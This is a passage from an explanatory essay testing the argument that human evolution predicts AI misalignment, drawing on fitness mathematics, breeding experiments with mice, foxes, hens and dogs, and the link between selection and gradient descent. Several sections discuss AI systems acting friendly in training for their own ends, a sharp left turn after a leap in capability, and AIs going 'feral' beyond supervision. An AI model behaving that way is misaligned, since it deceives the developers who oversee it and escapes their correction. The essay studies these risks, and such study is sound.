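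Such ordinary families can still produce a population explosion. The population has grown 1,600-fold, from 5 million people at the start of farming to 8.2 billion, but over 400 generations that averages only 1.9% per generation. This requires 2.04 surviving children per woman instead of 2. Growth has been faster since 1800 because death rates fell well before birth rates did.

### Absolute and relative fitness

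Suppose a species reproduces asexually and has two types, A and B, in equal numbers. Each A leaves three offspring, each B leaves two, and the parents then die.

| Generation | A, per founder | B, per founder | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 23% |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 12% |

After five generations, B has multiplied 32-fold but fallen from half the population to about 12% of it. Someone who counts individuals will call B a great success, while someone who tracks its share will say that selection is removing it. Both are right, and much of the disagreement over human fitness comes from people using different ones of these two measures.

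Natural selection concerns the last column. The geneticist George Price wrote the change it produces as

Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *w̄* is the average number, *z* is the trait in question, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the trait and the number of offspring go together. If *z* is 1 for type A and 0 for type B, the first generation gives 0.25/2.5, so A's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If every individual had left twice as many offspring, the top and bottom of the fraction would both have doubled and A would have gained exactly as much. Growth that all the variants share therefore drops out.

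Selection can even shrink a population. The writer Kaj Sotala cites an example from an evolution textbook in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks. The taller plants spread because they take the light from their neighbours. Once every plant is tall, they shade each other, use much of their energy to grow wood, and produce less fruit than the bushes did. The species ends up producing fewer offspring, even though selection favoured trunks at every step.

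*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that biologists think in terms of a variant's share of the gene pool because they mostly study sexual species, where variants compete within a common pool. This explanation has some merit. When a species is spreading into empty territory, the variants that gain share are often the ones that increase the species' total numbers, and the two measures diverge only once the territory is full. The distinction matters a good deal for humans because, over the last two centuries, the population has grown very fast while family sizes have varied widely.

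### Humanity as a success

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes the boldest case against Soares in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell argues that if a typical species of great ape counts as a mild success, humans have done more than 10,000 times better. His factor is about right, since the other great apes number in the hundreds of thousands at most. He accuses Soares of criticizing a detail of the brain's design while ignoring how well humans have reproduced. Human brains can be good at producing more people even if people don't reason about gene copies, and a creature that constantly tried to calculate its fitness would probably have done worse.

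Cannell also argues that in a real failure, intelligent species would have become too clever to breed and died out, and we would find the ruins of their cities. We find none. This test is reasonable in principle, but humans are the only species known to have built cities, so the absence of ruins is almost no evidence of how often such species survive. There is also a selection effect, which Cannell acknowledges, because if humans had died out in this way, nobody would be here to discuss it.

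Cannell then argued with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection among human ancestors was nearly all between rival genes within the species, and by that standard people today pass up obvious chances to increase their genes' share. Cannell replies that individual failure is normal, since in many species most individuals never reproduce and selection keeps only a few of many variants. He thinks the species should be judged as a whole, by its score as a species.

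But this reply doesn't distinguish an animal that fails to breed from one that chooses not to. A male elephant seal that loses every fight leaves no pups however hard he tries, whereas a couple who stop at one child because they want to travel could have had another. Cannell is right that the reason makes no difference to selection, but it matters a great deal for working out what kind of aims selection produced.

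TekhneMakre also argues that human population growth was a by-product. People invented farming and medicine for their own reasons, and the resulting power over their surroundings temporarily increased the number of copies of human DNA. A species with almost any aims would have wanted that power. Cannell objects that calling the growth temporary assumes a future collapse that nobody has observed. That objection is fair, but the by-product argument doesn't depend on predicting a collapse. It already fits the history, in which people first used their new power to keep themselves and their children alive and then, in one country after another, to have fewer children.

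Cannell argues that a large population can serve the outer criterion well even if nearly every member is indifferent to it, because individual quirks average out. He draws a hopeful lesson for AI, expecting the same of a large and varied population of AI systems. But if one system suddenly took over the world, he says, the comparison with the species would no longer hold and disaster would be more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something close to that case, so on this point the two sides disagree less about biology than about how many powerful AIs there will be.

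Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024). She defines natural selection very broadly, as the tendency of the world to fill up with whatever is good at existing, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She argues that humans were selected for existing and have a decent chance of spreading through the galaxies and lasting an extremely long time, though she also sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first. She finds it surprising that urges suited to 200,000 BC would work out so well.

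Grace's commenters made two good replies. One pointed out that Price's equation contains no term for total existence, so selection can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction. Another said that survival and expansion help with nearly any goal, so we should expect capable creatures to pursue them whatever they were selected for, and their survival doesn't show that they value what they were selected for. The second reply is worrying for AI, because a system that lasted for billions of years while pursuing something worthless would also pass Grace's test.

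### What people want

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares defends the claim in the title, which others had disputed, by imagining two offers. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job for your fitness by calculation, and to make you more attractive to compensate for any lost charm. In the second, they offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that would promote your genes as effectively as possible. A creature that wanted fitness would accept either offer immediately. Soares expects, surely correctly, that most people would find the second abhorrent.

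He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would probably have produced one already. People also love their children and often want them very much. But he asks whether parents care that their children have genomes at all, and doubts that they would stop loving a child who moved to a silicon body. In *A lot of people want kids*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves their personality unchanged. They expect parents would eventually welcome it for their children.

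These are thought experiments, and people are bad at predicting what they would do in strange situations. Sperm donation offers better evidence because the opportunity is real. A child conceived from donated sperm carries half the donor's genes, just like a biological child he raises, but requires an afternoon of his time instead of twenty years. Men who wanted fitness would compete fiercely to donate and would pay for the chance. As the book's website points out, sperm and egg banks have to pay the donors.

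Sperm donation is a smaller opportunity than it sounds. Sperm banks turn away most applicants, and many countries limit the number of families one donor can help (the United Kingdom's limit is ten). If every man applied, hardly any would have more children as a result. Still, the argument depends only on the fact that men don't queue to donate, whereas people do queue, and pay, for places at famous universities.

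Some men do take the chance. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, has claimed to have helped more than 100 couples conceive through sperm donation, according to Longreads. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on his patients. Cannell cites donors who broke the law as proof that some humans strongly pursue fitness. TekhneMakre accepts that a few probably count, but rejects Elon Musk, whom Cannell also mentions, because a very rich man who was really trying could have far more children than Musk has. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, whose title now begins with "Deprecated", defends a looser standard, by which someone who pursues fitness through rough proxies is a maximizer, though a mediocre one. Almost any animal would meet that standard, so the word "maximizer" would no longer separate the cases under debate.

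Most people want a moderate number of children. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans gave an average of 2.7 as the ideal number of children for a family, about one more than American women have. So low birth rates reflect late marriage, costs and bad luck as well as preferences. But even if everyone had the number of children they considered ideal, they would have only about a quarter as many as the Hutterites had.

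### Carrying out adaptations

A commenter on Soares's post summarizes evolutionary psychology's standard account of this. Before the 1980s, biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness. This was a useful simplification, and few biologists believed that animal brains contain this goal. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the model even as a description of behaviour. On their account, selection leaves an animal with many separate adaptations, each responding to something that used to correlate with fitness, such as sugar, a healthy-looking mate or a crying infant. The animal carries out these adaptations, and whether that increases its fitness depends on its environment.

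Contraception is the obvious case. Sexual desire spread because it led to sex, which led to babies. The pill and the condom let people act on that desire without conceiving. In his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky notes that people have no instinctive revulsion against condoms, and that sexual pleasure doesn't depend on any check that the act could lead to conception. Such a check would have gained our ancestors almost nothing, because there was little for it to detect.

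Other animals also follow cues that no longer lead to offspring, even when they haven't become more intelligent. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males of an Australian jewel beetle species were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown, shiny and dimpled, like an enormous female. A cue that had always worked failed because the beetles' surroundings had changed. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's main point that selection for a result can produce a creature that pursues something else, but it also shows that this can happen without a leap in ability. The human leap mattered because it let people change their own surroundings so much and so fast.

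Contraceptive technology explains less of the fall in births than one might think. In the United States the fertility rate fell from about 7 children per woman in 1800 to little more than 2 in the 1930s, decades before the pill. Couples limited births through late marriage, withdrawal, abstinence, abortion and simple barriers. Cannell notes that devices like condoms are thousands of years old, and Sotala adds that people have always been able to limit their families by infanticide and neglect. Large numbers of people had therefore decided that they wanted fewer children, and the fall wasn't simply the result of a new device preventing births while people went on wanting sex.

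### Do small families pay off later?

Choosing to have fewer children might increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can give each of them more food, schooling and property than parents with six. If the two then marry well and have large, secure families, their parents could end up with more great-grandchildren than the parents of six. The claim that behaviour no longer promotes fitness would then be wrong.

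Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with Swedish records. They began with about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 and used national registers to follow their descendants until 2009, reaching a fourth generation. They measured social success by school marks, university education and income, and reproductive success by whether descendants survived, married and had children.

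Descendants of people who had few children did better at school and earned more, and this advantage lasted across generations. It was greatest in families that were already well off, presumably because they had more to divide. But these descendants were no more successful at reproducing, so people who had more children ended up with more descendants. The number of children in one generation was a good predictor of the number of descendants several generations later.

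Kaplan and colleagues had found the same thing in 1995 among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, with no sign that an intermediate family size did better. Neither study can rule out a benefit that appears only in a catastrophe. James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that rich families with few children might outlast poor ones with many because they survive famines, and Sweden had no famine in the years studied. However, a strategy that leaves fewer descendants in every ordinary generation can leave more in the long run only if disasters are frequent or very deadly.

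The Swedish result suggests that the desire for wealth and status is no longer as closely tied to fitness as it was. In a study of English wills from around 1600, Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton found that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest, so this desire was then a fairly good guide to fitness. Modern parents act on the same desire when they have two children and pay for both to get degrees, but they end up with fewer descendants. Some of the old link remains, though. Martin Kolk found in 2022 that, among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children.

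### Will low fertility last?

If wanting few children reduces fitness, selection should eventually act against that preference. Several commenters on Cannell's post make this point and conclude that the present is a temporary phase, in which people who want large families are already replacing people who don't. Birth control would speed this up, because selection acts much more directly on the wish for children when people can choose whether to have them. When sex reliably led to babies, a person could leave many descendants without wanting any.

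Genetic studies have found evidence that this kind of selection is happening. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared the genomes of more than 780,000 people of European ancestry and found 43 places where common variants are associated with having more children or with having none. Jonathan Beauchamp reported in 2016 that, among older Americans, the variants that predict more schooling were associated with having fewer children. He estimated that this was lowering educational attainment by about a month and a half per generation, far less than each generation was gaining for other reasons. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found that women's age at first birth on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and they attributed much of the fall to genetic change.

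Price's equation gives a rough idea of the speed. If the trait is the number of children itself, and a fraction *h*² of the variation in it is heritable, then the average should rise in each generation by *h*² times the variance divided by the mean. Common variants account for perhaps a tenth of the variation. With a mean of 1.6 children and a standard deviation of 1.3, the gain is

0.1 × 1.69 / 1.6 ≈ 0.1 children per generation.

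At that rate, a country's fertility would take about five generations, or 125 years, to rise from 1.6 back to 2.1 children per woman if nothing else changed. But other conditions nearly always change, and since the 1960s world fertility has fallen by more than one child per generation, about ten times as fast as this selection could raise it.

Researchers disagree about how much inheritance will raise future birth rates. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that the UN's projections are too low because they ignore it. Children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly take after their parents. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that inheritance alone can't guarantee growth. Too many children of large families may choose small ones, and the high-fertility groups may drop below replacement. Hutterite families have shrunk by roughly half since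 1950, which is a reason not to extrapolate confidently from a group's current fertility.

For the argument about AI, how long selection takes to correct human behaviour matters more than whether it eventually does. It may well do so within a few centuries, which is very quick for evolution, but in the meantime people can change their surroundings again, and some hope to change their own biology. An outer optimizer that needs many generations to respond is a poor safeguard against creatures that act within one. Whether gradient descent has the same weakness depends on whether developers keep training a system while it acts and notice when it goes wrong.

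### Is fitness a target at all?

Sotala argued in 2023 that the debate rests on a loose way of speaking. Selection favours particular traits, he says, and fitness only measures how strongly. In England, selection favoured light peppered moths while tree trunks were pale, dark ones after soot blackened the trees, and light ones again when the air cleared, because birds ate the moths that stood out. Anything that selection favours has high fitness by definition, so "selection for fitness" means only "selection for whatever selection favoured". On this view, humans never had a single aim to abandon. They were selected to want sex, to want children and to look after them, among other things, and they still do.

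*Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and finds that each measures the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

The blogger dynomight takes the opposite view in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. Genes that make people laugh at your jokes won't spread if you never reproduce, so there is no selection for the sub-goal by itself. A commenter on Sotala's post made the point more fully, arguing that each moth colour became common because it helped moths survive and breed in the surroundings of the time. One can describe this history as a list of favoured colours, but survival and breeding explain why the colours changed as they did and predict what comes next. I see no biological reason to reject either description, but the one based on survival and breeding is more useful.

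Sotala accepted part of this and separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He agrees with the weaker version, which says that a trained behaviour carries on for its own sake once it exists, so it may stop serving its original purpose when circumstances change. The stronger version says that human behaviour has become unrecognizable by the standard that shaped it, and that AI will probably go the same way. He rejects that because most people still want children and spend much of their lives caring for them. The commenter answered that the argument depends only on the weaker version, because a drive can stay the same while its results change completely. This is especially true of a drive as open-ended as curiosity, which once led people to taste unfamiliar plants and now leads them to build rockets.

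*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly treat fitness as copying a molecule, when selection propagates inherited traits. An animal could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell without becoming any fitter, and human red blood cells discard their DNA. If traits count rather than DNA, parents who choose the DNA-free treatment lose no fitness, provided that their children still resemble them and can pass on that resemblance. The post concludes that humans are at least partly aligned with selection, since most people want a future full of people broadly like themselves.

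This considerably weakens the story about DNA-free children. A commenter on Grace's essay had already noticed that the past doesn't settle such cases. Every gene that selection ever favoured was made of DNA, so the record fits both the claim that selection favoured DNA and the claim that it favoured heredity in any material. The critic's rule has exceptions, such as transposable elements, which the critic mentions in a footnote. These are stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves and mostly do nothing for the body that carries them. Together with their remains, they make up nearly half of the human genome.

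The objection does not answer the point that men don't line up to donate sperm, because a donor's children inherit his traits as well as his DNA. Wanting a future full of people is also different from wanting one's own traits to become more common relative to other people's. The critic suggests that stronger reproductive urges might have left our ancestors less time for everything else and so produced fewer people by 2026. That may be true, but a commenter replied that nobody can measure this, whereas anyone can count babies, and the number is far higher than chance would produce and far below the maximum.

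### What failed to carry over

Nobody could have pursued inclusive fitness as such before William Hamilton described it in 1964. Whether a genome could encode such an abstract aim is a separate question. Our ancestors wanted food, sex, standing, safety and the welfare of their kin. Some also wanted descendants, which is as close to fitness as ordinary human aims come. Cannell gives the example of the old nobility, who talked of bloodlines. But a nobleman who wanted an heir to his name and lands did not want to maximize copies of his genes through his sisters' children.

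Even their behaviour only roughly maximised the number of surviving children. In the 1980s Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated that Ju/'hoansi mothers would have the most surviving children if they gave birth about every four years, which was their typical spacing. Later researchers disputed his calculation, and Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that Ache women could probably have raised more children by having them closer together. Either the gap between what people did and what would have maximised their fitness was too small for selection to reduce, or selection had not reduced it yet.

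Humans never pursued fitness itself, so the claim that this pursuit failed to carry over is wrong as it stands. Their drives carried over very well. People in Seoul want sex, sweet food, respect and healthy children, much as people did on the savanna. But satisfying those drives no longer leads as reliably to leaving more descendants than one's neighbours, because people have changed their environment.

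Put that way, the claim survives most of its critics' objections, and it has a different implication for AI. If humans are a guide, an AI system, like Soares's hungry ape, may want something other than the intended aim from the start. A developer who expects the aim to be lost, and so looks for the moment when a good system turns bad, may then find no such moment. The human case is mixed evidence about how far the system's behaviour would stray from what its developers intended, since people love the children they have but have about a quarter of the number they could.

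## Breeding experiments: what selection for a chosen outcome does to motives

Animal breeders choose a criterion, look at the animals they get, and change the criterion if they don't like the result. Nobody supervised the natural selection that formed human drives, so nobody could step in when those drives stopped leading to more descendants. But breeders, like natural selection, act only on genomes, so their experiments show what selection does to motives when someone has chosen the outcome in advance.

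### Mice that run

In 1993 the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues began breeding mice for how much they ran on wheels. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes the design. The researchers bought 224 mice, let them breed at random for two generations and divided their descendants into eight closed lines. In four lines, they bred only the male and female that ran the most in each of ten families. In the other four, the controls, they chose breeders without regard to running. Each young mouse had a wheel for six days, but only the revolutions on days 5 and 6 counted. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* explains that this kept fear of the unfamiliar wheel from affecting the results.

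By generation 10, the selected mice ran about 75% further per day than the controls, a gain of roughly 6% per generation. They mostly ran faster rather than for longer. Eventually they ran about three times as far as the controls, but the gap then stopped growing, although Garland's group kept selecting.

A mouse might run further because it wants to or because its body makes running easier. Ordinary rodents enjoy running enough to learn to press levers to reach a wheel, and *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* cites evidence that a run can be a stronger reward than tasty food. Selection seems to have changed the brain's reward system. *Brain region-dependent gene networks associated with selective breeding* reports that selected and control mice differ in the activity of dopamine-signalling genes in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward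 and movement. According to *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior*, drugs that stimulate or block one family of dopamine receptors make highly active mice run less but have no effect on inactive ones.

Justin Rhodes and colleagues came closer to measuring the motive itself in 2003. They let mice get used to their wheels and then blocked access. While the wheels were blocked, the selected mice had more brain activity than the controls in several regions involved in reward. The researchers compared this activity to craving. Selected mice are also more active in cages without a wheel.

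By contrast, when Terry Belke and Garland let mice press a lever to get 90 seconds of running in a 2007 experiment, the control mice pressed more than the selected ones. Perhaps 90 seconds is too short to satisfy an animal that runs for hours. So selection changed these mice's motivation to run, but not simply by strengthening an existing desire.

The selection also changed traits that the experimenters were not selecting for. In two of the four selected lines, a gene variant that roughly halves the muscle mass of the hind legs became common. The selected mice also build smaller nests and are quicker to attack crickets.

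Still, the motive ended up close to the criterion, although the mice want to run rather than to score well on days 5 and 6. It ended up close partly because a mouse alone with a wheel has few ways to raise the count except by running, and partly because mice liked running to begin with.

### Foxes that like people

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut continued the experiment after he died. They started with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and scored whether it fled or bit, tolerated touch, or came forward wagging its tail. They usually bred from no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited the foxes' contact with people, so that friendliness would have to come from the genes.

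By the sixth generation, some pups were whining for attention and licking the experimenters as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 that these "elite" foxes made up 18% of the pups in generation 10, 35% in generation 20 and 70 to 80% when she wrote. The foxes seem to have become less afraid of people rather than better at hiding fear. After 12 generations, their baseline stress hormone levels were little more than half those of unselected farm foxes. When researchers transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups took after their genetic mothers.

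Floppy ears, curly tails and white patches also appeared, and many biologists came to see these as by-products of tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account in 2019. Belyaev's foxes descended from a population farmed on Prince Edward Island, Canada, since the 1880s. Photographs taken on Canadian farms decades before the experiment show foxes with spotted coats and foxes that were calm around people. The popular story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations is therefore wrong.

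The criticism weakens the story about ears and coats more than the result about behaviour. A head start can't explain why the tame line differs so much from unselected and aggressive foxes of similar farm stock. But the head start suggests that Belyaev made an existing friendliness common instead of creating a new motive. He also had only one tame line, so his evidence is weaker than Garland's comparison of four lines with four others.

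People who have kept these foxes as pets describe them as affectionate but hard to house-train. Belyaev's selection for friendliness produced little obedience.

### Hens that kill their neighbours

Hens in a shared cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower egg production if those hens lay more by bullying the others. Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a bully lays 10 more eggs a year because she takes food and space, while each of her eight cage-mates lays 5 fewer. The bully is then the best layer, so the breeder picks her. Once all nine hens are bullies, each gains 10 eggs from her own bullying and loses 40 to the others', so each lays 30 fewer eggs a year than she would in a peaceful cage.

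William Muir of Purdue University began an experiment in 1982 that used a different criterion for selecting hens. He housed those with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each group as a whole according to how well it laid and survived. He reported the results in 1996.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
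| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen placed in a cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Mortality in generation 4 was about the same as among unselected hens caged alone, so cage-mates had almost stopped killing each other.

Muir and James Craig also compared these birds with a commercial strain that breeders had selected mainly for the egg records of individual hens. With twelve untrimmed hens to a cage, 89% of the commercial hens died during the trial, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of Muir's. The commercial strain came from different stock and had a different breeding history, so the comparison isn't perfect. But Muir later tested the idea on quail from a single stock. Selecting birds for their own growth led to more deaths and no gain in weight, but when he also selected for their effect on cage-mates, the birds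 became heavier.

The commercial breeders bred hens that met the criterion partly by harming other hens, which nobody had wanted. Muir mostly fixed the problem within three generations by changing what he counted. Natural selection can't make that kind of correction, so the result supports the view that a watchful trainer makes a big difference. However, dead hens are easy to notice, and a breeder is less likely to correct a harm that appears only after the animals have left the farm.

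### Christiano's bred humans

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano says he thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy, mainly because people can shape AI training deliberately. If people were actively bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to let others correct them or switch them off), he thinks they would quite likely have both traits throughout the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program at every stage, he thinks it might break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

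The breeder's equation gives a sense of what such a program could do. The average of a trait rises in each generation by

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *h*² is again the heritable share of the variation and *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Choosing the top 5% makes *S* about 2.06 standard deviations. If *h*² is 0.25, a plausible figure for a personality trait, friendliness rises by about half a standard deviation per generation. After ten generations the average person would be friendlier than all but about one in several million people today.

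This calculation supports the first part of Christiano's claim but depends on two generous assumptions. One is that useful variation doesn't run out, although it seems to have run out in Garland's mice. The other is that the breeders measure friendliness itself. In practice they would select people who score well on a test of friendliness, and some of those people could be charming but want something else.

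Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally make it want reward, and that at some level of ability very different motives would all produce good behaviour in training. He draws only a tentative conclusion from breeding, but he has argued that docility should be much easier to breed than devotion to some complicated goal. The foxes fit that view, since a general liking for people was enough to pass Belyaev's test.

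### Dogs

Humans have bred dogs to live with them for longer than any other animal. *Are AIs like animals*, a forum post, dates the first domestication of wolves to about 23,000 years ago in Siberia, though researchers' estimates differ by many thousands of years. Domestication changed the animals' motives as well as their behavior. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues found that when dogs and their owners gazed at each other for a long time, levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rose in both. Hand-raised wolves rarely met their owners' eyes, and the researchers found no such effect in them.

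One critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that dogs are a better model of AI training than humans are. A dog breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which behaviour counts as success, much as AI developers choose training data and rewards. On this view, a dog should be judged by whether it turned out as its breeders wanted rather than by whether it maximizes its fitness, and most dogs pass that test, since few attack people unprovoked.

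Breeders have had less control over dogs' motives than the argument suggests. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and sequenced the DNA of about 2,000. Breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. Modern breeders have selected mostly for looks and have accepted serious side effects, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs.

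The critic also admits that a superintelligent dog might not want what people want. It might replace us with ideal owners who love it and play with it more than any human could. Ordinary dogs don't reveal this problem, because they can't make better owners and depend on the ones they have.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, also argues that AI development resembles domestication more than natural selection, but it warns of grave danger if AIs go "feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Dingoes, for example, descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago and that went feral. After many generations without breeders, most dingoes now hunt for themselves and avoid humans.

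### Breeding without a leap in ability

Defenders of the evolution argument can reply that the mice, foxes, hens and dogs never became much more intelligent, so their friendliness has never been tested by the kind of change that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares made a similar point about chimpanzees, which follow human cues better than squirrels do. He sees no reason to expect that this would make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to replace its hunger drive with calculations about fitness. He also expects AI systems to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, and thinks this will give people a false sense of security.

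The reply is mostly right about the facts. The closest thing to an exception among the foxes is a new social skill, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that tame fox kits were as good as dog puppies at using a pointing hand to find food, even though nobody had selected them for that ability.

Breeders have also selected animals for ability. Starting in the 1920s, Robert Tryon bred one line of rats in Berkeley for making few errors in a maze ("bright") and another for making many ("dull"). By the seventh generation the two groups hardly overlapped. But in 1949 Lloyd Searle found that the bright rats weren't better at every kind of maze. They were more strongly driven by food, while the dull ones seemed more afraid of the apparatus. In the 2010s, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains. After two generations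 the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained ones, and were quicker to explore and less stressed in a new environment. So selecting for ability can shift an animal's motives, although neither experiment produced a difference in ability close to that between a chimpanzee and a human.

The defenders' reply shows that breeding hasn't been tested across such a gap, but not that it would fail there. The fox experiment had a breeder but involved no leap in ability like the one in human evolution, and nobody has seen the two together. Because human evolution had no breeder, it can't settle how much one would have helped.

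The answer also depends on how suddenly intelligence grows. Christiano, who expects fairly smooth progress, thinks developers will keep training their systems as intelligence increases. A breeder who made foxes 1% smarter in every generation could test each generation's temperament and stop if it got worse. If the foxes instead became much smarter in a single generation, the breeder could learn about their new motives only from animals that might already be out of control.

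Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that an intelligent designer differs from evolution in an important way, because it can check, anticipate and adapt. But he doubts that developers will have enough foresight, and doesn't see the companies making the effort. He says developers aren't training AI systems on technologies nobody has invented yet, just as selection never tested our ancestors' response to condoms. His example is a digital copy of a person who edits their own mind until they want nothing except to work as an accountant. Similarly, a breeder can choose only between animals that behave differently in the situations they have met.

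Tigers show how a trait can escape selection for this reason. They are bright orange, which would stand out to animals that see orange and green as distinct colours, but their prey can't easily tell the two apart, so the colour didn't stop tigers from catching them. Selection by human raters could similarly leave an AI with dangerous traits that none of the raters' tests reveal.

Animal breeders have an advantage over AI developers here because they start with a creature whose basic drives they know. Foxes, for example, already had social instincts that selection could strengthen. A neural network starts with random weights, though a language model's early training on human text partly makes up for this.

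The analogy's biggest gap is that the foxes didn't know why people were stroking them. A person in Christiano's breeding program would understand what the testers wanted, and someone who valued having children could act friendly in order to have them. An AI that understood its training could also act friendly for its own ends. Christiano doesn't deny this danger, but he disputes Yudkowsky's view that people can learn little about it in advance. He argues that developers could study deceptive behaviour in weaker systems before any system is capable enough for a successful deception to be fatal.

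## The mathematics: when selection and gradient descent take the same step

The fourth claim in the argument from evolution is that gradient descent resembles selection closely enough for the human story to apply to AI training. We can check part of this claim with pencil and paper. Biologists have an equation for one generation of selection, engineers have one for one step of training, and under certain conditions the two give the same step. The comparison assumes that a genome corresponds to a network's weights. Many critics dispute this, but we grant it here to see how far the mathematics goes.

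### Two equations for a single step

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δ*w* = −η∇*L*.

As before, *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and ∇*L* for its gradient, a list with one slope for every weight. The step size η is called the learning rate.

The counterpart for selection is the equation used earlier for the change in a population's average traits over one generation, which the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

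Δ*z* = *G*β.

The selection gradient β measures how fast the logarithm of fitness rises as each of the average traits in *z* increases. The genetic covariance matrix *G* is a square table whose diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait and whose other entries measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another. If we treat the negative of log fitness as the loss *L*, then β equals −∇*L*, and the two equations differ only in that *G* replaces η.

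Lande's equation follows from Price's, by which the change in an average trait is the trait's covariance with the number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, gives a derivation with two main assumptions. One is that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes a second term from Price's full equation. The other is that fitness follows a straight line near the population's average. For two traits,

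*W* ≈ *W̄* + *a*₁(*z*₁ − *z̄*₁) + *a*₂(*z*₂ − *z̄*₂),

where *W* is an individual's number of offspring, a bar marks an average, and *a*₁ is the number of extra offspring for each extra unit of trait 1. The covariance of *W* with trait 1 is then *a*₁ times the variance of trait 1, plus *a*₂ times the covariance of the two traits. Dividing by *W̄*, and writing β₁ for *a*₁/*W̄*, gives

Δ*z̄*₁ = Var(*z*₁)β₁ + Cov(*z*₁, *z*₂)β₂.

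Trait 2 works the same way, and the two lines together are Lande's equation. In real organisms only part of the variation is heritable, so biologists count only that part in *G*. With a single trait, Lande's equation becomes the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*.

### A trait that rises against selection

Suppose the two traits are leg length and arm length in some ape, in units that give each a heritable variance of 1. Most genes that lengthen the legs also lengthen the arms, so the covariance is 0.8. Longer legs raise fitness, with a slope of 0.1, while longer arms lower it, with a slope of −0.05. Lande's equation gives

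legs: 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.06

arms: 0.8 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.03.

The arms get longer even though longer arms reduce fitness. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would have lengthened the legs by 0.1 and shortened the arms by 0.05.

The gradient is the sum of a part that lengthens both limbs equally, (0.025, 0.025), and a part that lengthens the legs and shortens the arms, (0.075, −0.075). Most of the benefit lies in the second part, but the population's variance is 1.8 in the first direction and only 0.2 in the second. Multiplying each part by its variance gives (0.045, 0.045) and (0.015, −0.015), which add up to the answer above. The resulting step is 53 degrees away from the steepest direction and raises log fitness only 60% as much as a plain gradient step of the same length.

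The detour can be temporary. As the legs approach their best length, the fitness slope for leg length shrinks, and once it falls below 0.0625 the arms start to shorten. If fitness has a single peak and *G* keeps some variation in every direction, the population ends up at the same place as plain gradient descent. If *G* has no variation in some direction, the population cannot move that way, however strongly selection favours it.

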